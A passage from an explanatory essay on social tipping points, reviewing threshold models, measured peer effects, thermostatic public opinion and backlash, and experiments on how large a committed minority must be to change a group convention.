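| 35.5% | 12% |
| 35% | 99.9% |

The campaign's first one-point cut in the average threshold raises adoption by about 0.1 point. The cut from 37 to 36 percent raises it by about 2.2 points, and just below 35.5 percent the low-adoption state disappears and nearly everyone adopts. Adoption then stays at 99.3 percent even if the campaign ends and the average threshold returns to 50 percent, so this is tipping in the strict sense.

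Yet the first nudge had less effect in this group than in the very mixed one, which has no tipping point and where the nudge added 0.66 points. A small push can tip a group only if the group is already close to its tipping point. This group has two stable states whenever its average threshold is between 35.5 and 64.5 percent, a range of 29 points. If the group is in the low state and its average threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, a one-point nudge has about a 1 in 29 chance of tipping it.

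### How strong influence must be

The bell curve is only one case. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, give a condition for a model in which people weigh their own tastes against a wish to do what others do. The group settles where

m = tanh(β(h + Jm))

Here m is the average choice, which runs from −1 if nobody adopts to 1 if everybody does. The private advantage of adopting is h, J is the strength of the wish to conform, and β is larger when people's tastes are more alike. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve whose steepest slope, at its centre, is 1, so the steepest slope in this model is βJ. If βJ is below 1, the group has one stable state. If βJ is above 1 and h is not too far from 0, the group has two stable states with an unstable one between them. For example, when h is 0 and βJ is 1.5, the stable states are at about 7 and 93 percent adoption.

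Conformity alone therefore doesn't determine whether the response is smooth or abrupt. In any model of this kind, the slope of the response is the strength of influence multiplied by the density of people who are close to indifferent. Even if people care a great deal about what others do, one more adopter will bring in few others when few people are undecided at that moment. Doubling the spread of tastes offsets doubling the wish to conform.

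Krueger and colleagues compare Granovetter's model to a bundle of fibres that share a load. Suppose 100 fibres hold 100 kilograms, each carrying 1 kilogram. If ten snap, each of the others must carry 1.11 kilograms. If none of the others can bear more than 1.1 kilograms, the whole bundle fails at once. If only three of them are that weak, those three break, the load on the rest rises to 1.15 kilograms, and the damage may stop there. Krueger and colleagues report that when strengths vary widely, damage can build up gradually with no single catastrophic threshold. When strengths vary moderately, the cascades of breakage grow larger as collapse approaches.

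Variety among the switches smooths the response only if it is very wide. In the textbook version of the model, where fibre strengths are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, the bundle still collapses suddenly once half its fibres have broken. Each break puts more load on every surviving fibre, so the feedback strengthens as the damage spreads. A sceptic who argues that differences between people prevent a tipping point therefore needs to show that those differences are wide enough.

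### When variety starts a cascade

Differences between people can also set off a cascade, though in other cases they prevent one. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot unprompted, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If somebody who needs to see two rioters replaces the person who needs to see only one, the riot stops at one person. Newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the crowds are almost identical.

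The thresholds in the first crowd are evenly spaced, so the adoption curve follows the diagonal, with a slope of about 1 throughout. Almost any gap in the thresholds can stop such a cascade. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 were drawn at random from a city with this mix of thresholds, about half would produce one rioter or none. A full riot still requires people with different thresholds, because if all 100 had a threshold of 50, nobody would start.

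His second example uses a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25. When the standard deviation is small, hardly anyone riots, because nobody is willing to go first. As it grows, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. This is the same kind of abrupt change as in the table above, but it happens because the thresholds spread out, not because their average falls.

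Beyond that point, more variety reduces the number of rioters, to about 90 at a standard deviation of 50 and 66 at 100. The number approaches 50 as the spread grows without limit. Some variety makes a group that lacks starters easier to tip, because it supplies people who will start a riot. Further variety adds people who will not join under any circumstances, and when the spread is wide enough the group becomes impossible to tip.

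Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, added a little randomness to Granovetter's critical case. They drew 100 crowds of 100 people from a population with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, the riot reached nearly everybody in a quarter of the crowds and failed in the others. When people sometimes deviated from their thresholds, with an average error rate of 3 percent, the crowds converged on a full riot within about 25 rounds. These errors therefore made the outcome more predictable.

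A simple calculation suggests why. Someone who acts slightly at random behaves like someone whose threshold shifts from round to round. In this model, the shifts have a standard deviation of about 9 points. Combined with the differences between people, they give a total spread of about 15, well above the critical value of 12.2. The effect was weaker in small crowds, and outcomes remained hard to predict with only ten people.

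In *The Impact of Heterogeneous Thresholds on Social Contagion with Multiple Initiators*, Karampourniotis, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2015) simulated a network of 10,000 people with ten ties each on average. Each person adopted once a certain share of their contacts had, and this threshold was typically half. When thresholds were alike, adoption stayed local until the share of randomly chosen starters passed a critical level, and then it took over most of the network. Moderate variation in thresholds lowered that critical level, so fewer starters could set off a large cascade. With very wide variation, there was no critical level, and adoption rose smoothly with the number of starters. In the most extreme case, with thresholds distributed evenly between 0 and 100 percent, each additional starter added less adoption than the one before.

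The response can be smooth even when everyone has the same threshold. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, a simulation study, finds that people who all wait for the same share of their contacts to join can still join at very different stages of the overall change. Someone whose friends are mostly early adopters will join when few people in the wider population have, while someone with more cautious friends will join much later.

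### Trying to tip a harmful custom

These differences matter to governments and charities that hope to end a custom by starting a cascade. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020), in *The promise and the peril of using social influence*, studied this idea with models of female genital cutting. In many places where families cut their daughters, parents worry that an uncut girl will not find a husband, which gives them a reason to follow local practice. If every family would stop cutting once the same share of its neighbours had stopped, a programme would need to persuade only slightly more than that share, and the rest would follow.

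Real families disagree about cutting. Some fear the health risks and would stop as soon as a few others did, while others believe that cutting makes a girl virtuous and would hold out until nearly everyone had stopped. Efferson and colleagues show that when families differ in this way, there may be no tipping point, even if every family would go along with a large enough majority. An earlier survey by the same three researchers and others is consistent with this. Across 45 communities in the Gezira region of Sudan, the rate of cutting varied gradually from low to high, without the gap one would expect if identical families were coordinating.

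Differences between families also affect which families a programme should approach. Suppose a village has ten families, and each will stop cutting once a certain number of families have stopped: 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9, 9 and 9. A programme can persuade three families to stop for good. If it picks the three most willing, nobody follows, because the next family won't stop until six have. If it picks the families with thresholds of 3, 7 and 9, two more follow. If it persuades three of the most resistant families, the other seven follow one after another.

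The last strategy looks best only because the example assumes it works. In a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities, the people most in favour of cutting were the least likely to change their minds. If the programme in the ten-family village approached three resistant families and won over just one, nobody would follow. Efferson and colleagues conclude that approaching a representative sample is more robust. It leaves some willing families to follow the others' example and doesn't rely entirely on persuading the most resistant ones.

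In their simulations, however, families' thresholds before a programme began usually mattered more than the programme's size and target. When most families were already fairly willing to stop, others followed under almost any programme, but when most were resistant, few followed under any. The choice of size and target greatly changed the number of followers only when the distribution of thresholds was close to symmetrical. Where cutting also marks membership of an ethnic or religious group, the number of followers could depend on whether a programme broke that link. These results come from models, though the models include patterns observed in the field. They suggest that a planner should measure people's thresholds before counting on a cascade.

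### What measured peer effects imply

Very few researchers have measured a whole distribution of thresholds, but some have measured how much one person's choice changes another's. Calculating a response slope from that effect also requires knowing how many people each adopter influences.

Some of the cleanest evidence comes from Norway, which in 1993 reserved four weeks of parental leave for fathers. In *Peer Effects in Program Participation* (2014), Gordon Dahl, Katrine Løken and Magne Mogstad compared men whose children were born just before and just after the change. When the reform led a man to take leave, his coworkers became 11 percentage points more likely to take it when they had children later, and his brothers 15 points more likely. If each father influences one coworker and one brother, the slope is 0.26 and the social multiplier is about 1.35. With five coworkers and one brother,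 the slope is 0.7 and the multiplier 3.3. With eight coworkers and one brother, the slope would pass 1, the threshold for tipping. The same measured effect is therefore compatible with mild amplification, strong amplification or tipping, depending on how many coworkers each father influences. The slope must also fall as leave becomes common, since fewer fathers are left to persuade.

The peer effect among Californian solar households is nearly one percentage point, but calculating the slope also requires knowing how long the effect lasts. If it occurs only once, the slope is about 0.01 and the multiplier is negligible. But panels stay on the roof, so the effect could recur. If the extra chance recurred every month for five years, the slope would be about 0.6.

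Robert Bond and colleagues reported in *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (2012) that a Facebook message on the day of the 2010 American elections brought about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their friends. Dividing the second number by the first gives 4.7 extra voters for each person the message moved, far above the level needed for tipping. This ratio is misleading because the friends were not responding only to those 60,000 people. Millions of users saw the message, and many who would have voted anyway may have mentioned it or clicked a button to say that they had voted. The 280,000 extra votes were therefore partly an effect of the message's wide reach.

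The case for slopes above 1 is stronger for teenage smoking. *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria* (Bisin, Moro and Topa, 2011) fitted a Brock and Durlauf-type model to data on school students and their friends. It found strong influence both among friends and across whole schools, and its estimates allow the same school to settle at a high or a low rate of smoking. In its simulations, a change in school policy or in the number of friends could cause a large shift between the two. The conclusion depends on how well the model separates influence from smokers' tendency to befriend one another.

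## When does a shift provoke a push in the opposite direction?

In the previous section, fathers who took leave and neighbours who bought solar panels all made other people more likely to do the same. But a change can also discourage further change. Some diners abandon a restaurant once it becomes fashionable, and voters who wanted a tax cut may stop asking for one after they get it. Such negative feedback can keep a group from tipping even when its members copy one another a great deal.

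### The arithmetic of pushback

Suppose again that a campaign brings in b points of a group directly, and that s is the response slope. Now let k be the number of people in a hundred who turn against the change for each point by which adoption has risen. The group settles where the total rise, x, equals the direct push plus the followers minus the people put off:

x = b + sx − kx

which gives

x = b/(1 − s + k)

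With b = 1 and s = 0.4, adoption ends up 1.67 points higher if k is 0, 1.0 if k is 0.4, and 0.71 if k is 0.8. In the middle case, copying and pushback cancel out, leaving only the campaign's direct effect. Doubling the campaign doubles all three results, so the response stays proportional.

Whether the group tips depends on s − k. A group with a slope s of 1.2 would tip without pushback, but a pushback k of 0.4 lowers the net slope to 0.8, so each point of direct push produces a total shift of 5 points instead of tipping the group. Even convincing evidence of strong copying therefore doesn't show that a group can tip.

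Pushback in proportion to a shift can shrink the shift but not reverse it, however strong the pushback is. A group can end up on the other side of where it started only if the reaction is out of proportion to the change, arrives late, or is directed at the campaign itself.

### The public as a thermostat

Political scientists have measured pushback most carefully in opinion about government spending. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that

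R = P* − P

where P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the level it actually gets, and R is its relative preference, meaning how much more or less it wants. A thermostat set to 20°C calls for heat when the room is at 17°C and stops at 20°C, although nobody has touched the setting. In the same way, voters may stop asking for more defence spending because the government has supplied it.

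American surveys measure R fairly directly, because respondents say whether the country spends too little, too much or about the right amount. Wlezien subtracted the "too much" share from the "too little" share to get net support for more spending. He then compared yearly changes in net support with changes in inflation-adjusted federal budgets from 1977 to 1991.

| Budget that rises by 1 percent | Change in net support for more spending on it |
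|---|---|
| Defence | −2.70 points |
| Welfare | −0.14 |
| Health | −0.06 |
| Education | −0.04 |
| Big cities | −0.01 |
| Environment | −0.01 |

A 5 percent rise in the defence budget would lower net support by 13.5 points, enough to turn a 10-point lead for "too little" into a small lead for "too much". These estimates allow for Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union, which raised demand for defence, and for economic optimism, which raised demand for social programmes. The defence result is based on only 15 years of data, but it barely changed when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases.

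Of the five social programmes, only welfare showed a response that Wlezien could distinguish from zero. He suspected that people seldom hear about the budget of any one programme and know only whether social spending in general is going up or down. When he used total social spending instead, he found a response, but a 1 percent rise in spending lowered net support by only 0.18 points, a fifteenth of the figure for defence.

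The formula also implies that thermostatic opinion counteracts policy changes that go beyond what the public wants, but not changes in what the public wants. Suppose a government spends 20 units more than the public wants, and each year's budget closes a quarter of the gap. The excess falls to 15 units, then to about 11, and eventually disappears. But if a campaign persuades the public to want 20 units more, the same yearly adjustments raise spending to the new level and keep it there.

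### Where the thermostat works

Later American data show much the same pattern. In *What moves (spending) mood?*, Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025) studied education, the environment, health and welfare from 1976 to 2019. People mostly responded to total social spending rather than to the budget for each area. An extra $100 billion, in 2012 dollars, lowered net support by about 2 points in the same year. Education was the exception, with no reliable response.

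Net support was also about 3 points lower under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones, regardless of the budget. Some people may assume that a Democrat is spending more. The preferred level of spending also rose as the economy grew. Total social spending could therefore climb for four decades without satisfying the demand for more, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the public always pushes policy back to the same level.

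Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of democracy*, expected the public to respond most in countries where a single government is clearly in charge. In a federal country such as Canada, a national cut may coincide with a provincial increase, so voters can't easily tell which way policy has moved. Soroka and Wlezien's 2005 study of Britain, *Opinion–Policy Dynamics*, fits this expectation. British voters responded to spending in particular areas, perhaps even more than Americans did. When Soroka and Wlezien extended the comparison to 17 countries in 2012, they found the thermostatic pattern again, with political institutions affecting its strength. But Soroka (2017) acknowledges that the public doesn't respond in every country or every policy area.

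### American views on immigration

Some of the largest recent swings in American opinion have been on immigration. These figures, all from June polls, come from Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026).

| Share of Americans who | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| want immigration decreased | 55% | 30% | 29% |
| want immigration increased | 16% | 26% | 31% |
| call immigration a good thing | 64% | 79% | 73% |
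| favour hiring significantly more border agents | 76% | 59% | 49% |
| favour deporting all immigrants living in the country illegally | 47% | 38% | 39% |

The share of Americans who wanted less immigration fell from 38 percent to 28 percent between 2016 and 2020, roughly Donald Trump's first term, and then nearly doubled under Joe Biden. It fell again after Trump returned to office, restricted immigration and oversaw a sharp drop in illegal border crossings. Each time, opinion moved against the president's policy, as the thermostatic model predicts.

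But the averages combine at least two reactions. According to Gallup's *Surge in U.S. Concern About Immigration Has Abated* (2025), the share wanting less immigration fell most among Republicans, from 88 to 48 percent in a year. Since 85 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of immigration, most were probably satisfied rather than repelled. Support for mass deportation and more border agents fell mainly among Democrats and independents. For them, Brookings' *Americans are changing their minds about Trump’s immigration policies* (2025) offers a different explanation, that many Americans objected to how the administration was carrying out its policies.

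Another difficulty is that a pure thermostat should change only how much more or less immigration people want, yet the share who said immigration is a good thing also rose by 15 points. Either people's underlying preferences had changed too, or they were answering both questions from a general impression of how things were going. The rise partly reversed in 2026, when the share of Republicans calling immigration a good thing fell from 64 to 50 percent.

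Commentators described shootings in Minneapolis early in 2026 as a "tipping point" in these attitudes. Ipsos' *Where Americans stand on immigration* (2026) says the softening was real but "didn't happen overnight". Gallup's figures support Ipsos, because nearly all the fall in the share wanting less immigration had happened by June 2025. In an AP-NORC poll from the summer of 2026, reported by the Greek news site enikos.gr, about half of Americans thought Trump had gone too far on deportations. That share had also held steady for more than a year.

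### Backlash against a group

People can want less of a policy after getting more of it without having changed their minds. Backlash is a stronger reaction, in which people become more hostile to a group or a norm because it has gained ground. Campaigners for minority rights have often been told to go slowly to avoid it.

Benjamin Bishin and colleagues tested whether gains in gay rights provoke a backlash in public opinion (*Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, 2016). In online experiments, they showed people news about such gains and then measured their attitudes. They also compared opinion before and after the US Supreme Court's 2013 rulings on same-sex marriage. They found no backlash among the general public, groups already inclined to dislike gay people, or people whose psychological traits might have made them react badly.

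This is good evidence against a general rule that progress provokes hostility. It is less informative about earlier decades, because by 2013 about half of Americans already supported same-sex marriage. Eugene Ofosu and colleagues reported a more mixed pattern in 2019. Anti-gay bias fell faster after states legalised same-sex marriage themselves, but rose in states that allowed it only after the Supreme Court's national ruling in 2015. The states differed in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it suggests that people may react differently to a change they see as imposed from outside.

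Some experiments find backlash. Ryan Enos (2014) hired pairs of Spanish speakers to wait for randomly chosen trains on platforms in mostly white suburbs of Boston, at the same time every weekday for two weeks. After three days, passengers on those trains wanted less immigration than passengers on the other trains. After ten days the effect was weaker, which suggests that familiarity had begun to reduce it.

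Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) paid American Twitter users to follow an automated account that reposted messages from the other political side. After a month, Republicans who followed the liberal account had become more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account had become slightly more liberal, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Pushback in proportion to a shift could not have made the Republicans more conservative, however large k was. They seem to have reacted against the messages themselves, which would make the direct push, b, negative for them.

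### Organised opposition

A shift can also meet organised opposition while public opinion stays the same. Congress sent the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have banned sex discrimination, to the states in March 1972, and 30 of the necessary 38 ratified it within a year, a pace that might have suggested it had passed its tipping point. Phyllis Schlafly's STOP ERA campaign then organised against it in the remaining states. Only five more ratified, five voted to withdraw their approval, and the amendment missed its 1982 deadline, although polls had generally shown majority support.

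The sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg argued in 1996 that counter-movements tend to appear when a movement shows signs of success, it threatens somebody's interests, and its opponents have political allies. This opposition needn't grow in proportion to the shift. It may not appear until a court ruling or a vote alarms people with money and organisations, and it can outlast the push that provoked it, so a single constant k describes it badly.

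Laws and public opinion can move in opposite directions, as they did on same-sex marriage. In 2004, the year after the highest court in Massachusetts ruled in favour of same-sex marriage, 13 states amended their constitutions to ban it. Yet in Gallup's polls, national support rose from 27 percent in 1996 to about 70 percent in the early 2020s. Bishin and his co-authors later argued in a book that political and religious leaders often create what looks like a spontaneous backlash against gay rights. If they are right, new laws are poor evidence of a public backlash.

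### Correcting the score

Online ratings allow cleaner experiments on pushback. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) worked with a news website where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers randomly gave an up-vote to some of the 101,281 new comments, gave a down-vote to others and left the rest alone.

One false up-vote on a comment made the next viewer 32 percent more likely to up-vote it and raised its final score by 25 percent on average. On the same site, a false down-vote attracted further down-votes, but it attracted even more up-votes from users who apparently thought the comment deserved better. The comment's final score was about the same as if the researchers had left it alone.

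The effect of up-votes also varied with the subject, appearing in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics or general news. This variation is a reason not to assume a single value of k for a whole population. The experiment tested only one artificial vote at a time, so it could not show whether a larger push would have crossed a threshold.

An undeserved lead can disappear even if no one deliberately corrects the score. Suppose 60 percent of listeners choose between two songs on quality, and 80 percent of them pick the better one. The other 40 percent copy a randomly chosen earlier listener. If false counts give the better song only 20 percent of past choices, the next listener has a 56 percent chance of picking it (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). Its share therefore rises over time towards 80 percent. Arnout van de Rijt made the general argument in *Self-Correcting Dynamics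 in Social Influence Processes* (2019). He reanalysed experiments in which influence had initially made inferior options popular, and found that the better options tended to recover, as the best songs did in the Music Lab study with falsified counts.

This recovery requires enough people to judge for themselves. If nearly everyone chose whichever song was ahead, the worse one could stay ahead indefinitely. Recovery can also be slow, because it takes many new votes to outweigh a large number of old ones, and a song that spends a year in obscurity may never get that many.

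In an earlier set of field experiments, van de Rijt and colleagues (2014) gave randomly chosen people or projects an early success, such as a donation to a crowdfunding appeal or signatures on a petition. Recipients later did better than others, but the benefits grew less than proportionally with the size of the gift. Near a tipping point, one would expect them to grow more than proportionally.

### When pushback is absent or late

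On some questions, opinion has moved in one direction for decades. Atkinson, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner (2021), in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, divide issues by how opinion changes. On issues where the two main American parties regularly disagree, opinion tends to move against the party in power. But on a small group of cultural questions, including equality for women, racial minorities and gay people, it has moved steadily in a liberal direction under presidents of both parties. In Gallup's polls, for example, approval of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4 percent in 1958 to 94 percent in 2021. Part of such a trend comes from younger generations replacing older ones, a process that thermostatic reactions to policy don't stop.

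A steady trend of this kind isn't evidence of tipping either. It shows only that k was too small to stop the change. A rise spread over sixty years could come from slow persuasion, generational replacement or a multiplier well below the tipping level.

Pushback also depends on people noticing the change. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Soroka and Wlezien say that television and newspaper coverage gives the public a good signal of where national policy is heading. The public responds only weakly to individual social programmes, which suggests that pushback is weaker without such a signal. A shift too gradual or obscure to make the news may therefore meet no thermostatic resistance. This possibility also matters for small biases in AI systems.

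When the signal arrives late, people react to a situation that has already changed. *Optimal control policies for evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback* (2018) models a population that responds to outdated beliefs about a shared resource, and so adjusts its behaviour at the wrong time. The same effect appears in the campaign at the start of this section, still with b = 1, s = 0.4 and k = 0.8, if in each round people copy the latest level of adoption but push back against the level two rounds before it. Adoption climbs to 1.56 points above its starting level by the third round, falls to 0.16 points below it by the sixth, and is back to 1.51 points above it by the ninth. The swings shrink very slowly towards the earlier level of 0.71 points. If k were 1, they would grow. Someone who polled this group only in the third and sixth rounds could easily mistake the fall for a lasting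 reversal.

When only part of a population pushes back, opinion can split. If a campaign moves half of a country 3 points towards a policy and the other half 3 points away, the average doesn't change and the campaign appears to have had no effect. Taylor (2025), in *A Trump effect on immigration policy attitudes?*, finds that before 2020 Trump polarised Americans on immigration, and that people's views of him affected their positions on the policy more than their views of Barack Obama had. By 2026 people were also divided about the facts. Baum, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Immigration Attitudes Public Opinion Turns Against Administration Policies*, report that agreement with the claim that enforcement mainly targets violent criminals had risen among Republicans and fallen among independents. A thermostatic response depends on how people perceive current policy, and these two groups no longer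 perceived it in the same way.

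## Is there a fixed share at which a minority changes the group?

Pushback can stop a group from tipping, but some groups do tip. The clearest cases come from laboratory experiments, where researchers can test slightly larger minorities each time to see whether they win over the rest of the group. The results have made 25 percent a popular estimate of the committed share needed to change a group. Other researchers and campaigners have proposed 3.5, 10, 30 or 40 percent.

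### Naming a face

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a face. In each round, members met in random pairs and each typed a name for it. Partners gained 10 cents each if they typed the same name and lost 10 cents each if they did not. Players saw only their own and their partner's answers, did not know the group's size, and earned nothing for agreeing with the group as a whole. Even so, every group soon settled on one name.

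Then a few members who were working for the researchers began typing a different name and kept typing it until the game ended. In five groups, this committed minority made up 21 percent of the group or less, and by the final round an average of only 6 percent of the ordinary players were using the new name. In the other five groups, the minority made up 25 to 31 percent, and in all five, most of the ordinary players adopted the new name. Even with minorities of 25 to 27 percent, adoption reached 72 to 100 percent. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more person than the minority that failed.

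Ten groups is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If the size of the minority made no difference, the chance that the five successes would fall in exactly the five groups with the largest minorities would be 1 in 252. The result also fits poorly with a proportional response, in which a minority of 25 percent would win about a fifth more converts than one of 21 percent. Adoption in the groups with larger minorities was at least 12 times the average in the others. But no group had a minority between 21 and 25 percent, so the experiment cannot show whether adoption jumps at one point in that gap or climbs steeply across it.

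The experiment also did not test persistence, which the strict definition of a tipping point requires. The committed members kept using the new name throughout, so it is unknown whether the name would have lasted without them. It probably would have lasted in groups where nearly everyone had adopted it, because players would have kept meeting partners who used it.

### What commitment involved

The committed members did more than hold a strong opinion. They all began pushing the same name at the same moment, never gave way, looked like any other player, and had no earnings to protect. In a group of 24 with six committed members, each of the six would at first meet another of them in only 22 percent of rounds. A real player who behaved this way would lose nearly 6 cents a round while an ordinary player gained about 5, so many volunteers would probably give up.

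The ordinary players had no reason to prefer the old name, and nobody was committed to defending it. Few real customs are so easy to abandon. For example, some of the Sudanese families in the research on genital cutting valued the custom itself and weren't just trying to fit in. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional attachment can make people more resistant to change, and write that 25 percent is "not expected to be a universal value".

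### How memory and pay move the threshold

Centola and colleagues predicted a threshold of about 25 percent before they ran the experiment. In their model, each player remembers the names used by their last 12 partners and types the most common one. They chose 12 because it fitted how people had played an earlier version of the game. In large simulated groups with this memory length, the old name disappears once the committed minority exceeds about 24.2 percent of the group.

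Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, derived an exact formula for this model. Let C be the committed share of the group and r the share of all answers that use the new name. Let Φ(r) be the chance that the new name fills most of an ordinary player's memory, counting a tie as half. The group settles where

r = C + (1 − C)Φ(r)

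The right-hand side is an adoption curve. A larger committed minority raises the curve, and the group tips when the curve is high enough to eliminate the two lower equilibria.

If players remember three names, a player uses the new name when at least two of their last three partners used it, so Φ(r) = 3r² − 2r³. With 5 percent of the group committed, about 1 percent of the ordinary players use the new name at any time. With 10 percent committed, about 7 percent do, and with 11 percent, about 13 percent. Once the committed share passes one in nine, or 11.1 percent, everyone eventually adopts the new name.

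Longer memories protect the old name, because players need to hear the new one many more times before it outweighs what they remember.

| Names each player remembers | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | any share above zero |
| 3 or 4 | 11% |
| 12 | 24% |
| 25 | 31% |
| 100 | 40% |

The threshold approaches 50 percent as memory grows without limit. The 25 percent figure therefore depends on how much people remember in this particular game. Someone who has used a word or followed a custom for decades may respond to a much longer history.

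The threshold also depends on how much players gain from matching on each name. In the model, the size of the reward makes no difference if both names pay the same, but if the new name pays twice as much as the old, a minority of less than 10 percent is enough. Centola and colleagues say that when players are biased towards the old convention, the minority needs to be "only marginally larger". That can be true only of a mild bias. If the old name pays twice as much, a player who remembers 12 names switches for certain only when at least nine of them are the new name, and the threshold rises to about 43 percent.

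The threshold also depends on how players choose a name. In an older model, the naming game, players pick at random from the names they have recently learned instead of choosing the most common one. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) gives a threshold of about 10 percent for that model, or 7 percent if only the listener updates after each conversation. When Centola and colleagues changed only the rule for choosing a name, the threshold rose from about 10 to about 24 percent.

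### Groups that kept a harmful norm

In the naming experiment, researchers supplied a committed minority. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tested whether groups would change without one. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each period, members met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. Then members' rewards began to change at random times, until everyone would have earned more if the whole group had moved to green.

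Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was larger when more of the group had chosen the other colour. The first people to move to green therefore paid the most. Let b be the extra reward for choosing green, p the largest possible penalty, and q the share of the group already choosing green. If the penalty rises in proportion to the share choosing the other colour, someone who chooses green expects to lose p(1 − q)², and someone who chooses blue expects to lose pq². The difference is p(1 − 2q), so green becomes the better choice once q passes

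0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

This threshold is 30 percent of the group if b is 40 percent of p, and 43 percent if b is 14 percent of p.

Green took over in five of six groups where the threshold was 23 percent, in all six where it was 30 percent, and in none of the six where it was 43 percent. In another six groups, members set the penalty themselves. Their choices put the threshold at 40 percent on average, and only one group changed. Members were especially likely to raise the penalty after losing a lot of money through mismatches, and the higher penalty made it harder to leave a norm that was costing everybody money.

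Andreoni and colleagues' model predicts that groups will reach the threshold unaided if it is below about 35 percent and will rarely do so if it is higher. It correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of these 24 groups. The 35 percent figure is the highest threshold that groups like these can be expected to reach on their own, not another estimate of how large a minority must be to win. No condition set the threshold between 30 and 43 percent, so the exact figure comes more from the model than from the data. But success fell from 11 of 12 groups to none of six, a much sharper drop than a gradual decline would suggest.

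In five further conditions, the threshold stayed at 43 percent but the researchers changed something else.

| What changed | Groups that moved to green |
|---|---|
| Members voted in a poll on which colour they preferred | 5 of 6 |
| Members learned how preferences had changed in other groups | 4 of 6 |
| The group was smaller | 3 of 6 |
| The four people who had longest chosen the winning colour got a reward | 3 of 6 |
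| Members saw one another's choices at once | 1 of 6 |

Across all nine conditions, 28 of the 54 groups abandoned blue. Among conditions with the same threshold of 43 percent, the number of groups that changed ranged from none to five out of six, depending largely on what members expected others to do. Knowing the threshold would not have been enough to predict the result. Fast feedback may have helped so little because would-be leaders saw at once that almost nobody was following them. People who led the change tended to be more willing to take risks and less fond of conforming, and most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout.

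### Estimates from 0.3 to 43 percent

Published estimates of the critical share vary far more than the experimental results do. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), a study of conventions among AI agents, cites theoretical estimates of 10 to 40 percent for human groups, and observational studies in which minorities as small as 0.3 percent set off changes in language and society. In *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025) put the usual figure at around 25 percent but find that tipping can occur between 10 and 43 percent, and may not occur at all if people are resistant.

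These estimates measure different things. Some count only people who never waver, as in the naming experiment. Others count everyone who has adopted the new behavior so far, including people who might change back. The figures for corporate leadership count women, who may not agree on what to change.

Small changes in a model's assumptions can also produce very different thresholds. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated people who follow the majority of their neighbours. A committed minority that stayed in place needed to make up about 25 percent of the population to change the group. If its members occasionally swapped places with a neighbour, it needed only about a tenth of that, because they could win over one neighbourhood after another.

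The threshold in this simulation also fell the longer it ran. Given enough time, even a small minority nearly always won, so the critical share means little without a time limit. This happens partly because nobody is permanently committed to the old convention. The new convention can recover from setbacks, but once everyone has adopted it, the group cannot switch back. The same is true in Centola and colleagues' model, although a small minority there could take practically forever to win.

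The best known of the very low figures comes from research on protest. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Chenoweth later pointed out that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak, and activists adopted that figure as a target.

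In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), Chenoweth calls the figure a rule of thumb, not a law. It describes campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence, whose organisers were not aiming for it. Most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached 3.5 percent, and two that passed it failed, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011. People may also join a campaign because the government already looks weak, in which case high participation is partly a result of approaching success. Too few campaigns have been that large to tell whether the chance of success jumps at 3.5 percent or rises gradually with participation.

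### Kanter's four kinds of group

The 30 percent figure comes mainly from debates about women in companies and parliaments, which also helped to inspire the naming experiment. In Research Live's *Tip the balance*, Centola said he had started from an idea he credits to the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter, that a critical mass of women could overturn sexist norms in corporations.

In *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life* (1977), Kanter divided groups into four types. A uniform group has only one kind of member. In a skewed group, the minority is no more than about 15 percent, and Kanter called the people in it tokens. In a tilted group the minority is roughly 35 percent, and a balanced group is split between 60:40 and 50:50. She studied a large American company where about 20 women worked in a sales force of some 300. Their colleagues watched them closely, exaggerated their differences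 from the men and pushed them into stereotyped roles. Kanter expected that women in a tilted group would be able to form alliances and influence its culture.

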